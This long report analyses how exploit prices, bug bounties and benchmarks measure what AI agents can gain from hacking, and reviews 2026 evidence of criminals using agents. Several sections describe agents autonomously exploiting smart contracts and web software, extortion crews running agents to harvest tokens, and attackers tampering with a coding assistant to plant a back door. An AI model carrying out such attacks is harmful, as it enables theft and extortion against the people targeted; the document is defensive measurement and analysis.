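Someone who finds a flaw can exploit it, report it to the software's owner for a bug bounty, or sell a working exploit to a broker, who supplies governments and private organisations without telling the owner. Both kinds of buyer publish prices, but these don't directly measure how much a break-in is worth, a question that tests on ordinary software also leave open. Each buyer pays for something different, and neither pays for what a thief could take.

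### Published prices

Apple doubled its top bug bounty to $2 million in October 2025, according to MacRumors' *Apple Introduces $2M Bug Bounty for Spyware-Level Exploits* (2025). Apple reserves this award for a chain of exploits that does what the most advanced commercial spyware does, without the victim clicking on anything (Apple, 2025). Bonuses can raise the total above $5 million. Most payments are far smaller. Between 2020 and the announcement, Apple paid about $35 million to some 800 researchers, an average of roughly $44,000 each.

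Brokers advertise higher prices. The table lists Apple's awards alongside those offered by Crowdfense, a broker founded in 2017. Cybersecurity Help's *Exploit broker offers millions of dollars for iOS, Android zero-day exploits* reports the Crowdfense prices.

| Buyer | Type of exploit | Highest price | Date of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Remote attack, no click needed | $2 million, before bonuses | November 2025 |
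| Apple | Remote attack, one click needed | $1 million | November 2025 |
| Apple | Attack on a locked device in hand | $500,000 | November 2025 |
| Crowdfense | Attack by text message, no click needed | $9 million | By April 2024 |
| Crowdfense | iPhone | $7 million | By April 2024 |
| Crowdfense | Android phone | $5 million | By April 2024 |
| Crowdfense | Chrome browser | $3 million | By April 2024 |

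These are advertised maximums, and actual sales may have fetched much less. Crowdfense's full range starts at $10,000, according to Security Affairs.

On the iPhone, the broker's top price is three and a half times Apple's before bonuses. Part of the difference pays for secrecy. Crowdfense wants exclusive capabilities that nobody has reported, because its customers lose their access once Apple fixes the flaw. (Apple also wants silence, but only for a while. Apple refuses to pay anyone who publishes a flaw before the fix is out.)

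Prices also depend on the buyer's purpose. SecurityWeek reports that Operation Zero, a Russian broker, raised its price for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million, citing high demand. The broker added that the end user was "a non-NATO country". The hundredfold increase shows how badly that customer wanted access to phones, but it is little help in estimating how much money a thief could make from the same exploit.

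### When a price is a lower bound

A published price can put a floor under what a flaw is worth to the person who holds it:

value to the holder ≥ the larger of (q × bounty) and (r × broker's price)

Here q is the chance that the owner will pay, and r is the chance that the broker will. They may refuse if someone else reported the flaw first, if the exploit is unreliable or if the seller breaks their conditions. The floor also disappears if the holder can't or won't deal with the buyer.

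A bounty sets a floor on the value of having the flaw, but the gain from theft can be lower. Apple pays $1,000 for some reports that it considers low-impact, partly to encourage new researchers, and a thief might get nothing from those flaws. A bounty can also exceed the gain from theft when other defences limit the damage. Suppose an owner pays $100,000 for a flaw that exposes $1 million, but a withdrawal limit would stop a thief after $50,000. Reporting the flaw then pays at least twice as much as stealing. Without the limit, the thief might keep several times the bounty.

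A broker's offer comes closer to measuring the profit from corruption, because selling to a broker is a way to profit from breaking the system. If an attacker is willing to sell and has an exploit that meets the broker's conditions, the offer is a lower bound on what that attacker can gain. It isn't an upper bound, because the buyer presumably expects to get more out of the exploit than it costs. Some of that benefit, such as intelligence on a rival government, has no obvious price.

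Unclaimed bounties are also informative. Apple's bounty programme has covered Gatekeeper, which checks software before it runs on a Mac, since 2020, but nobody has sent in a complete bypass that works without the user's help. Apple now offers $100,000 for one. The lack of reports suggests that, at the awards offered so far, the search wasn't worth its cost to most people able to do it, or that those who tried were unlucky. This is evidence about how expensive Gatekeeper is to break only for the people who searched, with the tools they had. If an agent cuts the cost of the search from $50,000 to $500, the same bounty is worth pursuing at a hundredth of the chance of success.

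### BountyBench

The most direct attempt to score agents with bounties is *BountyBench* (2025), from Stanford. It consists of 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems, for which programmes had paid between $10 and $30,485. Each flaw gives rise to three tasks:

- Finding the flaw. The agent gets the system with no hint about the flaw and has to produce a working exploit. If it succeeds, it scores the award.
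- Exploiting the flaw. The agent gets the full bounty report and has to turn it into a working exploit. There is no dollar score for this task.
- Patching the flaw. The agent has to block the researchers' exploit without breaking the system's normal functions, and again scores the award.

Agents had three attempts at each task. "Custom" in the table means an agent the researchers built, which could only run commands in a terminal. The fees are the researchers' totals for the finding task.

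| Agent | Found | Awards for finding | Fees for finding | Exploited | Patched | Awards for patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, o3-high | 12.5% | $3,720 | $123 | 47.5% | 90.0% | $14,152 |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | $2,400 | $70 | 32.5% | 90.0% | $14,422 |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | $1,350 | $185 | 57.5% | 87.5% | $13,862 |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | $1,025 | $203 | 67.5% | 60.0% | $11,285 |
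| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | $1,080 | $66 | 40.0% | 45.0% | $3,832 |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | $125 | $115 | 37.5% | 50.0% | $4,318 |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0% | $0 | $44 | 55.0% | 50.0% | $4,420 |
| Custom, o3-high | 0% | $0 | $368 | 37.5% | 35.0% | $3,216 |

The researchers later added custom agents based on Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick. With these included, the custom agents' lowest scores were 17.5% for exploiting and 25% for patching.

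The commercial coding agents were much better at patching than at exploiting, perhaps because their tools suit editing code. Codex CLI also refused to continue for safety reasons in 14.1% of cases with o3-high and 11.2% with o4-mini, so its exploit scores probably understate what the models could do.

The dollar figures depend on a few awards. The best agent found only five flaws. Three others found two each, but their awards totaled $2,400, $1,350 and $1,025. The largest award was $30,485, more than twice the value of everything the best patching agent fixed. No agent's total in the table reaches that amount, so none of them got credit for that award.

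The benchmark's headline totals, $9,700 for finding flaws and $69,508 for patching them, add up the results of all eight agents. A flaw that all eight patched therefore counts eight times, although a real programme would pay for it once. The best agent's $3,720 for $123 in fees doesn't show that bounty hunting was that profitable, because every system in the test contained a known flaw worth paying for. A real hunter would also pay to search systems without one. On the other hand, agents got no credit for real flaws that the researchers hadn't recorded.

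When the researchers told agents the general type of weakness, the total for finding flaws nearly doubled to $18,705. They suggest that an agent could simulate this hint by trying each type in turn, since the standard catalogue has fewer than 1,000. At the best agent's average fee of about $3 per flaw, trying 1,000 types would cost about $3,000, four times the average award for the flaws it found. Trying only the 27 types in the benchmark would cost about $83, so the method could be profitable for a hunter who knows which types are plausible.

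*BountyBench* measures in dollars what agents might earn by helping owners, but gives only a success rate for attacks. This is its main gap for someone estimating an attacker's gain. The researchers left out a dollar score for exploits because the harm from an attack is harder to quantify than an award.

These scores are also old, since they come from early 2025 models. On Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), a different benchmark of finding and patching flaws, the best score was 80.4% in November 2026. The two benchmarks aren't comparable, but the newer one shows how cheap the work has become. The top model cost $3.66 per test, while MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4% at 5 cents per test.

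### Flaws that Google paid for

Browser flaws earn much higher awards. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. The agent has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, which is much less than a full exploit. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, triggered 58% of the flaws. GLM-5, a model anyone can download, triggered 13, or about 4%.

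The benchmark's website lists the award that Google paid for each of the 103 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The awards total $1,540,750, and the largest is $62,000. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 22 of these flaws, whose awards total $197,000 (13% of the full amount), according to SEC-bench's *Claude Code (v2.1.81) + Opus 4.6 (high)*. GPT-5.4 reproduced flaws whose awards total $486,000 (32%), according to SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)*.

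Opus 4.6's runs cost about $1,820 in total, so it reproduced flaws worth over $100 in awards for every dollar spent. Nobody could have claimed those awards again, because Google had already paid the people who discovered the flaws. But researchers can still use the list to check whether flaws with larger awards are harder for an agent.

| Award | Flaws | Reproduced by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None listed | 17 | 11 (65%) |
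| Under $10,000 | 42 | 6 (14%) |
| $10,000 or more | 44 | 5 (11%) |

The flaws without an award were clearly easier to reproduce. Among the rest, the size of the award made almost no difference, though the sample is small. GPT-5.4 reproduced at least six of the 12 flaws that had earned $55,000, one of them for $1.87 in fees. Some of the six have consecutive report numbers and may be closely related. Awards seem to depend more on how much damage Google thinks a flaw could do than on how hard it is to trigger, so a large award to human researchers doesn't mean that a flaw is safe from agents.

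### Paying for false reports

Language models also make it easy to write a bug report that looks convincing but is wrong. The best-documented case is the bounty programme of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. The programme opened in 2019 and closed on 31 January 2026. curl (2026) described the closure as an attempt to reduce "the terror reporting". The programme had received seven reports within 16 hours that month, according to It's FOSS (2026). TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) attributes the closure to fake and AI-generated reports that overwhelmed a small team.

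A simple model shows why a reward attracts such reports. If a report has a chance v of being valid, costs c to write and earns a bounty B when valid, sending it pays when

v × B > c

With a $500 bounty and $50 of labour per report, only reports with at least a 10% chance of being valid are worth sending. If a model writes one for 50 cents, a chance of 0.1% is enough. The owner, however, has to check every report, at a cost h each:

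owner's cost per valid report = B + h / v

At $50 per check, that cost rises from $1,000 to $50,500 as v falls from 10% to 0.1%. At 0.1%, the bounty is less than 1% of what the owner spends. These numbers are invented, but they show how a programme can become unaffordable while its posted price stays the same.

So a real flaw in curl would be worth as much to a thief as before, even though an honest finder would now earn nothing for reporting it. The project still wants reports. It first moved them to GitHub, decided that this was a mistake, and returned to the bounty platform HackerOne on 1 March 2026, still without rewards, as curl announced.

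Apple instead made proof easier to check. Its operating systems now contain "target flags", which a researcher captures to prove how much control an exploit gives. Apple can verify the capture automatically and approves the award before it has fixed the flaw. This greatly reduces h for the reports it covers. It also prevents bluffing, because a researcher can't capture a flag with just a plausible description.

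### Common flaws and rare ones

Cheaper discovery should lower the price of a flaw that many people can find. A broker's customer pays for secret access, which ends when someone else finds the flaw and reports it. Suppose this access is worth $50,000 a month. If there is a 1% chance each month that someone reports the flaw, the access lasts 100 months on average and is worth $5 million. If agents raise that chance to 5%, it lasts 20 months on average and is worth $1 million.

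A rare flaw can become more valuable when agents make other flaws cheaper to obtain. Attacks on phones and browsers usually chain several flaws together, and an incomplete chain sells for much less. Suppose a complete chain sells for $3 million and needs three flaws, two of which cost $500,000 each to obtain. A buyer could then pay up to $2 million for the third. If agents cut the cost of the first two to $50,000 each, the buyer could pay up to $2.9 million for the third. This assumes that agents can't find the third flaw too and that the price of the complete chain doesn't fall.

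Some evidence suggests that skills are uneven in this way. In Anthropic's tests on V8, only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models got past triggering a flaw and made any progress towards control inside the engine's sandbox, a barrier that contains the damage. Escaping the sandbox was even harder, so that may be the missing part, at least until more models can do it.

Top prices have risen as this argument predicts, but AI doesn't seem to be the cause. Crowdfense's highest offer went from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million by April 2024, when the best agents could manage only simple attacks on small websites. Apple attributes its 2025 increase to its own defences, which make exploits slower and harder to develop. It also lowered awards for types of attack that rarely occur in practice, which reflects its priorities rather than how easily people find the flaws.

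Prices moved for similar reasons before language models were useful to hackers. In September 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for an Android exploit, the first time it had offered more for Android than for iPhone. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) suggests Android's improving security as a possible reason. Security Affairs reports that Zerodium also cut its price for iPhone exploits that needed one click, citing "market trends".

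The evidence that prices are falling for common flaws is even weaker. The curl programme closed because of bad reports, not because good ones had become plentiful. While building and running their benchmark, Lee and colleagues found a new way out of V8's sandbox, and Google paid them $20,000, the same as it had paid for 22 of the 103 older flaws. A single award can't rule out a decline, but it shows that a flaw found with the help of agents could still earn an ordinary price in 2026.

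## Can the growth of simulated exploit revenue be extrapolated?

Xiao and colleagues reported in December 2025 that simulated exploit revenue had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. If that continued for another year, simulated revenue would grow from $4.6 million to about $2.8 billion. The trend is good evidence that agents were improving quickly, but it depends too heavily on a few contracts to support such a forecast.

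### How the 1.3 months was calculated

Xiao and colleagues added up what each model took from contracts that attackers had robbed after the model's knowledge cutoff. They plotted these totals against the models' release dates, with revenue on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line:

log₂(revenue) = a + t / T

Here t is the release date in months, a is a constant and T is the doubling time. Over the year, the best total rose from about $5,000 to $4.6 million, a 920-fold increase, or 9.8 doublings. The share of contracts exploited rose from 2% to 55.9%. If the two totals are exactly 12 months apart, revenue doubled every 1.2 months, close to the reported figure.

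The researchers used a bootstrap to put a 90% confidence interval around the line. They drew models at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, recalculated the line for each draw, and measured how much it varied. The interval shows how much the result depends on which models they tested, but it treats the contracts as fixed, so it understates the real uncertainty. If they had redrawn the 34 contracts in the same way, more than a third of the samples would have left out FPC, the most valuable exploit, and about one in eight would have left out both FPC and WebKeyDAO, the second most valuable.

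### A few contracts set the pace

FPC and WebKeyDAO make up 92% of the $4.6 million. Without them, the final total is about $370,000. Revenue then rose 74-fold, which is 6.2 doublings of about 1.9 months each. (This assumes that neither contract contributed to the first $5,000.)

The slower figure isn't necessarily right, since a real thief would have no reason to leave out the two most valuable targets. But whether a sample of 34 contracts includes such targets is largely luck. The researchers' data on thefts since January 2025 also include a simple contract called Hegic Options, with a listed loss of $104 million. Adding one exploit of that size to the final total would have cut the doubling time to about 0.8 months.

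The trend is just as sensitive to its starting point. The first figure presumably reflects a single exploit, worth $5,000, since 2% of 34 contracts is less than one. If that contract had held ten times as much, growth would look much slower.

The table shows how each of these choices changes the doubling time. The calculations use only the first and last totals and assume they are 12 months apart.

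| First and last totals | Increase | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 920-fold | 1.2 months |
| Last total from the best single model | 740-fold | 1.3 months |
| Without FPC and WebKeyDAO | 74-fold | 1.9 months |
| First exploit worth $50,000 | 92-fold | 1.8 months |
| One $104 million exploit added at the end | 21,700-fold | 0.8 months |

The second row uses Claude Opus 4.5's $3.7 million instead of the three models' combined best results. It covers a smaller set of 20 later contracts. That set includes FPC, which accounts for $3.5 million of the $3.7 million, but not WebKeyDAO, which an attacker robbed in March.

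This mismatch matters little. Gizmodo reported an earlier figure for Opus 4.5 of about $4.5 million on the full set of 34. The difference between that and $3.7 million is less than a third of a doubling, or about 11 days of growth at the reported pace.

Simulated exploit revenue would probably have grown faster with one attempt per contract instead of eight, because repeated attempts helped older models more than newer ones.

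### Better agents or richer targets?

Simulated revenue can grow for several reasons:

revenue = N × s × m × V

N is the number of contracts in the test and s is the share that the agent exploits. V is the average amount available in the contracts it exploits, and m is the fraction of that money it takes. The agent's skill determines s and m directly. Skill affects V only by determining which contracts the agent can exploit, since the contracts' users supply the money.

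During the year, the number of exploits rose from one to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. Average revenue per exploit rose from $5,000 to about $242,000, another 5.6 doublings, so it contributed more than half of the growth. Some of the increase in revenue per exploit came from skill, since Opus 4.5 took about three times as much from FPC as GPT-5 did, but that is only 1.6 doublings on one contract. Much of the rest reflects how much money happened to be in the contracts that newer models could exploit. Without the two largest exploits, about two-thirds of the growth came from the success rate.

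The success rate can't keep growing like this, because doubling it from 55.9% would take it past 100%. The fraction of the money taken also has a limit. Outside a benchmark, N and V can keep growing, but for reasons unrelated to AI. If the price of ether doubled, the same exploits by the same model would be worth twice as much in dollars.

Huang and colleagues' results show that revenue can be only loosely related to skill. The table shows, by difficulty, the scores of three OpenAI models (the average share of the real attacker's profit). Hard cases are those judged to need more than two hours of work.

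| Model | All cases | Easy | Medium | Hard | Simulated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.5% | 24.7% | 14.6% | 0% | $9.2 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | 40.0% | 47.6% | 30.7% | $25.3 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | 39.8% | 50.5% | 33.2% | $57.4 million |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the average score rose about 2.5-fold and revenue rose 2.8-fold. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, revenue more than doubled again, but the average score hardly changed. Someone who looked only at revenue would think that progress had continued at much the same rate.

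Huang and colleagues also found that agents typically earn nothing for many steps, then earn almost all their revenue in a few. A contract that holds a lot of money can therefore add its full value to a model's total almost at once. When the set of contracts is small, this makes revenue rise in jumps, and a line fitted through a few models can make the growth look smoother than it was.

### The curve in 2026

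Cheng and colleagues extended the curve in May 2026 with their test on 12 newer thefts. They included only Anthropic's models, but scored all of them on the same contracts, which removes the mismatch that affected Opus 4.5. They report a doubling time of 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and 0.7 months for models since then. (They attribute the 1.1 months to the original study, which gives 1.3.)

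So the growth accelerated, at least until Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. But the new estimate is uncertain because it covers models released within six months of each other, and the test has only a third as many contracts as the earlier one.

One contract, Truebit, probably dominates the totals again. Only Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited it, and a real thief took about $26 million from it. Mythos Preview's total was $35 million, and the next-best total, presumably Opus 4.7's, was about $20 million. If both models took most of what they could from Truebit, it accounts for more than half of each total. A model that narrowly failed to exploit Truebit would have looked several doublings behind.

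The change of contracts also makes it hard to join the two curves. Opus 4.5 came out about 4.4 months before Mythos Preview, and with a doubling time of 0.7 months, revenue would grow almost 80-fold over that period. If Mythos Preview is close to the fitted line, the line implies that Opus 4.5 would take about $450,000 from the new contracts, compared with the $3.7 million it took from the old ones. The same model's revenue could therefore differ about eightfold between the two sets.

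Small differences in the doubling time also become enormous over a year:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| 1.9 months | 80-fold |
| 1.3 months | 600-fold |
| 1.1 months | 1,900-fold |
| 0.7 months | 145,000-fold |

There seems to be no published SCONE-bench total for a model newer than Mythos Preview. The 12-contract set would be of little use for measuring a newer model, because Mythos Preview exploited every contract in it. A better model could raise the total only by taking more money from the same contracts.

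### Why the curve has to flatten

Xiao and colleagues expected the doubling to level off eventually, and Cheng and colleagues noted in May that it hadn't yet. The limit can't be far away, because both versions of SCONE-bench draw on DeFiHackLabs, the public collection of past thefts. Huang and colleagues could verify the attackers' profit in 539 of its cases, and they put the total at $1.1 billion. Starting from $35 million and doubling every 0.7 months, simulated revenue would pass that figure in about three and a half months. Agents sometimes take more than the original thief did, so $1.1 billion isn't a strict limit, but to stay on the trend they would have to outdo the original thieves by a growing margin.

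If simulated revenue kept growing at the same pace, it would soon exceed all the money in smart contracts, which OpenAI puts at over $100 billion. It would reach $100 billion in about eight months, or in about 15 months if it doubled every 1.3 months.

A test that replays past thefts mostly measures how close agents have come to matching human thieves. Fast growth on such a test shows that agents are catching up, and the growth should slow as they get closer, even if their skills keep improving. The test is of little use for predicting how agents will do after they catch up, because it leaves out flaws that no human attacker has exploited.

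### Other measures of progress

EVMbench scores also rose quickly, but not nearly as quickly as the dollar figures. OpenAI's exploit scores slightly more than doubled, from 33.3% to 71.0%, in the six months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex. (TechInformed gives the scores first published, 31.9% and 72.2%, which imply much the same rate.)

An independent test by Peng and colleagues allows a few more comparisons between successive models. For the GPT models, the table shows the best score across settings.

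| Older model | Newer model | Months apart | Older score | Newer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | 29.2% | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 36.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.8 | 37.5% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1 | 45.8% | 32.0% |

Three of the four newer models did better than their predecessors, one twice as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than its predecessor, although it was much better at detecting flaws. Its drop of 14 percentage points was only about three flaws, so any one comparison could be misleading. OpenAI's later models seem to have no comparable EVMbench scores, so it is unclear whether this pace has continued.

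Epoch AI avoids the problem of outliers by using the share of SCONE-bench contracts that a model exploits, not the dollars it takes. It combines this share with results from about 14 other security benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

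The SCONE-bench part of the index is flawed because it compares most models' success on the original 405 contracts with Mythos Preview's perfect score on the 12 newer ones. But Mythos Preview also made large gains on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the simulated networks of the UK's AI Security Institute, so the jump doesn't depend on SCONE-bench. Progress in exploit skill seems to be fast but uneven, since Mythos 5 was only modestly better two months later. The length of tasks that models can complete has also grown much more slowly than simulated revenue, doubling every 4.7 months by the institute's measure.

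Real losses have not followed that curve. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, republished an estimate that hackers stole $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Sypalo and Syrotin counted $1.32 billion for the first half of 2026, less than half the 2025 total. The two counts may use different methods, but even doubling every 1.9 months would have made losses in that half-year about eight or nine times those of the half-year before. The comparison is weak evidence about agents' skill, because both totals include thefts that didn't involve faulty contracts, and real attackers may not have had the best models. But it does show that simulated revenue can grow several hundredfold in a year without a similar rise in the money stolen.

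The SCONE-bench curve is therefore most useful for showing whether agents are improving and roughly how fast over a period of months. Agents became much better at exploiting contracts during 2025 and early 2026, and a model's success rate could be out of date within half a year. The dollar totals can't be projected because they depend so much on which contracts are in the test and how much money those contracts held.

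## Are AI agents already behind real thefts?

Criminals already use AI agents to break into companies, steal data and demand money for it, and at least one model provider's records document this well. The evidence that agents have stolen from smart contracts is much weaker. No published case seems to include logs, captured tools or a confession showing that an agent found the flaw behind a contract theft. Claims that AI helped with the largest cryptocurrency thefts of 2026 rest mainly on the timing and sophistication of the attacks.

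### What would count as evidence

The table lists the main kinds of evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A model provider's logs | What the attacker asked for and what the model did | Covers only that provider's models and the accounts it caught |
| The attacker's tools or servers | Which models the attacker used, and for what | May not connect the tools to a particular theft |
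| Traces in the exploit or the victim's systems | That AI produced part of the attack | Attackers can remove traces or plant false ones |
| A confession | How the attacker found the flaw | The attacker may exaggerate or lie |
| Timing and style | That attacks have changed | Many other explanations |

A thief who uses AI may not need it. For example, one who had a chatbot correct the English in a phishing email would probably have managed without it. An estimate of the profit from corruption depends on how much more an attacker can take with AI than without it, and even with complete logs, investigators could determine that only in part.

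Attackers who exploit a flaw that AI found may not have used AI themselves. A research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Attackers exploited it within four days of its public disclosure, and some installed programs that mine cryptocurrency, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

### The losses of April 2026

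Thieves took more than $650 million in cryptocurrency in April 2026, according to CryptoPotato's *AI Coding Agents Have Made All DeFi Unsafe, Security Expert Says*. Two thefts accounted for 89% of that.

| Theft | Amount | Share | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelp DAO | $292 million | 45% | Attackers corrupted an outside service that verified messages |
| Drift | $285 million | 44% | Attackers deceived staff |
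| All others | About $73 million | 11% | Various, including flaws in code |

On these figures, faulty contract code caused at most about 11% of the losses. According to Drift's post-mortem, summarised in Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink*, the hackers posed as a trading firm, spent months getting to know Drift's contributors, and tricked employees into authorising the transactions. They also invented a token and faked a trading history for it so that Drift would accept it as collateral. This exploited how Drift judged collateral more than any coding error.

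The Kelp DAO theft is harder to classify because some details were still unclear when Bloomberg published its article in May. Counting it as a code flaw would raise the maximum share for code to 56%.

Nick Carlsen, an investigator at TRM Labs and former FBI analyst, told Bloomberg that he strongly suspects North Korean hackers used AI to engineer both thefts, because the hackers had never worked this way before. More than half a dozen security researchers said that AI use can't be identified with certainty. They infer it from an attack's sophistication and methods, and from how hard the target would have been to find.

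This is the weakest kind of evidence in the table. Carlsen specialises in North Korean crypto crime, so his judgement deserves some weight, but a state-backed group can also improve by practising, recruiting or preparing for longer. If such a leap in sophistication is twice as likely with AI as without it, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the group used AI should now think 67%, which is well short of proof.

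The number of thefts may be better evidence of AI's role than the two largest thefts. Attacks on decentralised finance (DeFi, financial services that run on smart contracts) almost doubled between March and April to a record, and most were small. Widely available models could have this effect by making it cheaper to search for flaws, and the experts Bloomberg interviewed thought this was the likely reason. If they are right, AI contributed to many of April's thefts but to a small share of the money stolen, unless Carlsen is also right about the two largest. However, one month's jump could have other causes, such as a few attackers reusing the same method.

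### The argument over Aráoz's warning

On 26 May 2026 Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, announced that he considered all of DeFi unsafe. He had been privately advising friends and family to withdraw their money, even from Aave, MakerDAO and Compound, three of DeFi's most established projects. He argued that defenders have to fix every flaw while an attacker needs only one, and that coding agents can now search contracts faster and more thoroughly than any human team.

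Marc Zeller, founder of the Aave Chan Initiative, a group that works on Aave, replied that fewer than 10% of DeFi's problems in the past year came from flaws in code. He blamed most of them on badly chosen risk limits, poor collateral management and weak operational security. Sam McPherson of Phoenix Labs called the contracts of the leading platforms "quite safe these days". Another developer said that real exploits of smart contracts had almost stopped, although a thief had taken $26 million from Truebit's contract earlier that year.

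OpenZeppelin's own account of 2025 partly supports the critics. The company blamed most of that year's $3.4 billion in losses on stolen credentials, operational failures and code that developers released between audits. But an agent that scans constantly could reach newly released code before the next audit.

Both sides could be right, because they were mostly making different claims. Zeller described the causes of past problems, while Aráoz warned about what attackers could do with newer tools. If those tools had become good enough only in the last few months, a year's data would barely reflect them. Even a small share can be a lot of money, since ten per cent of $3.4 billion is $340 million, but Zeller's percentage counts problems, not dollars.

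Zeller's figure also doesn't show how much attackers use AI, because AI can help them deceive people as well as exploit code. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that no protocol is safe. If agents could already find a profitable flaw in any contract, the contracts holding the most money should have been among the first to lose it, and flaws in code should have caused a much larger share of losses.

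### Deception at cryptocurrency companies

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts think the hackers may have used AI to research targets and trick employees. Despite the headline, Constantin writes that nobody has confirmed this.

The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reports no evidence that AI was used in the theft. Binance's preliminary finding was that the attack began on an engineer's laptop, from which the hackers could make withdrawals. Goncalo Magalhaes, head of security at the security firm Immunefi, saw no sign of AI in the theft, but he thinks AI has made finding weaknesses cheap.

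There is better evidence from other attacks on cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a suspected North Korean group that set up fake recruiters to approach employees. The recruiters' photos carried SynthID, a hidden watermark for AI-generated images, so there is little doubt that the group used AI. But the watermark only proves that AI made the photos, and the account gives no figure for money stolen. (The group also tampered with victims' settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, so that starting it would install a back door. There, the AI tool was something the attackers exploited and not necessarily something they used.)

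### Extortion with AI agents

The best documentation of criminal use comes from model providers, who can see what attackers type to their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays.

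One affiliate broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attackers also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Elsewhere, affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom.

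A separate Russian-speaking group took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million through extortion or a sale. These sums are what the attackers wanted, so they don't show what anyone earned. The group later attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, reusing a method that had worked once. One of the ShinyHunters attackers claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had broken into and extorted.

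This is strong evidence that profit-seeking criminals use agents, but weaker evidence that agents supply rare skills. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money. Anthropic found that the attacks relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and that AI had mainly reduced the labour involved while leaving the possible rewards much the same. In the formula for an attacker's profit, the main change is therefore a fall in c(a), the cost of an attempt. Anthropic expects the saving in labour to make marginal targets worth attacking, which is consistent with the break-even formula.

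Two of Anthropic's other cases do involve new flaws. A team of Chinese-speaking spies used Claude in an automated search of network equipment and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. A lone French-speaking activist used it to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software for running websites, and broke into at least four sites. Neither attacker seems to have wanted money, but a thief could use the same abilities.

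Some attackers also avoid paying for the model. ShinyHunters affiliates switched their work to AI accounts stolen from victims and used one for about three weeks. Google's report describes an underground market where stolen access sells for 10 cents to $25 per million tokens. At those prices, the 115,000 tokens that GPT-5 used per target in *EvoPoC* would cost between 1 cent and $2.88. An attacker who steals the access directly pays nothing for it, but getting and keeping it takes work.

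### Google's November 2026 report

On 16 November 2026, Google reported that attackers had automated finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Two months earlier, Google had not seen any fully autonomous system attack real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In the most notable earlier case, a suspected profit-seeking attacker used an AI system to steal thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours.

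The new evidence came from a server that an attacker had left open to the internet. It held exploit_agent, a system that targets one-days. The system compares versions of popular web applications from before and after a patch, tries to work out which flaw the developers fixed, and then writes and runs an exploit. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the attacker seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

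Someone almost certainly built this system and meant to use it, since a note in its settings describes it as a pilot for automatic exploitation. There is less evidence of damage. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google didn't name the operator, say how many organisations were harmed, or establish that any exploit the system wrote had produced the stolen data. Some of the notes were in Russian, but Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* says this doesn't reliably show where the operator came from.

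Google seems to expect attacks more advanced than exploit_agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that the company expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. Current tools favour speed over stealth and leave plenty of traces, which makes them easier to detect and to attribute to AI.

The evidence for other cases in 2026 varies:

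- In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented that by finding it first.
- Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek to choose targets and start attacks without further instructions. The confirmed damage, however, came from exploits that the attacker carried out by hand.
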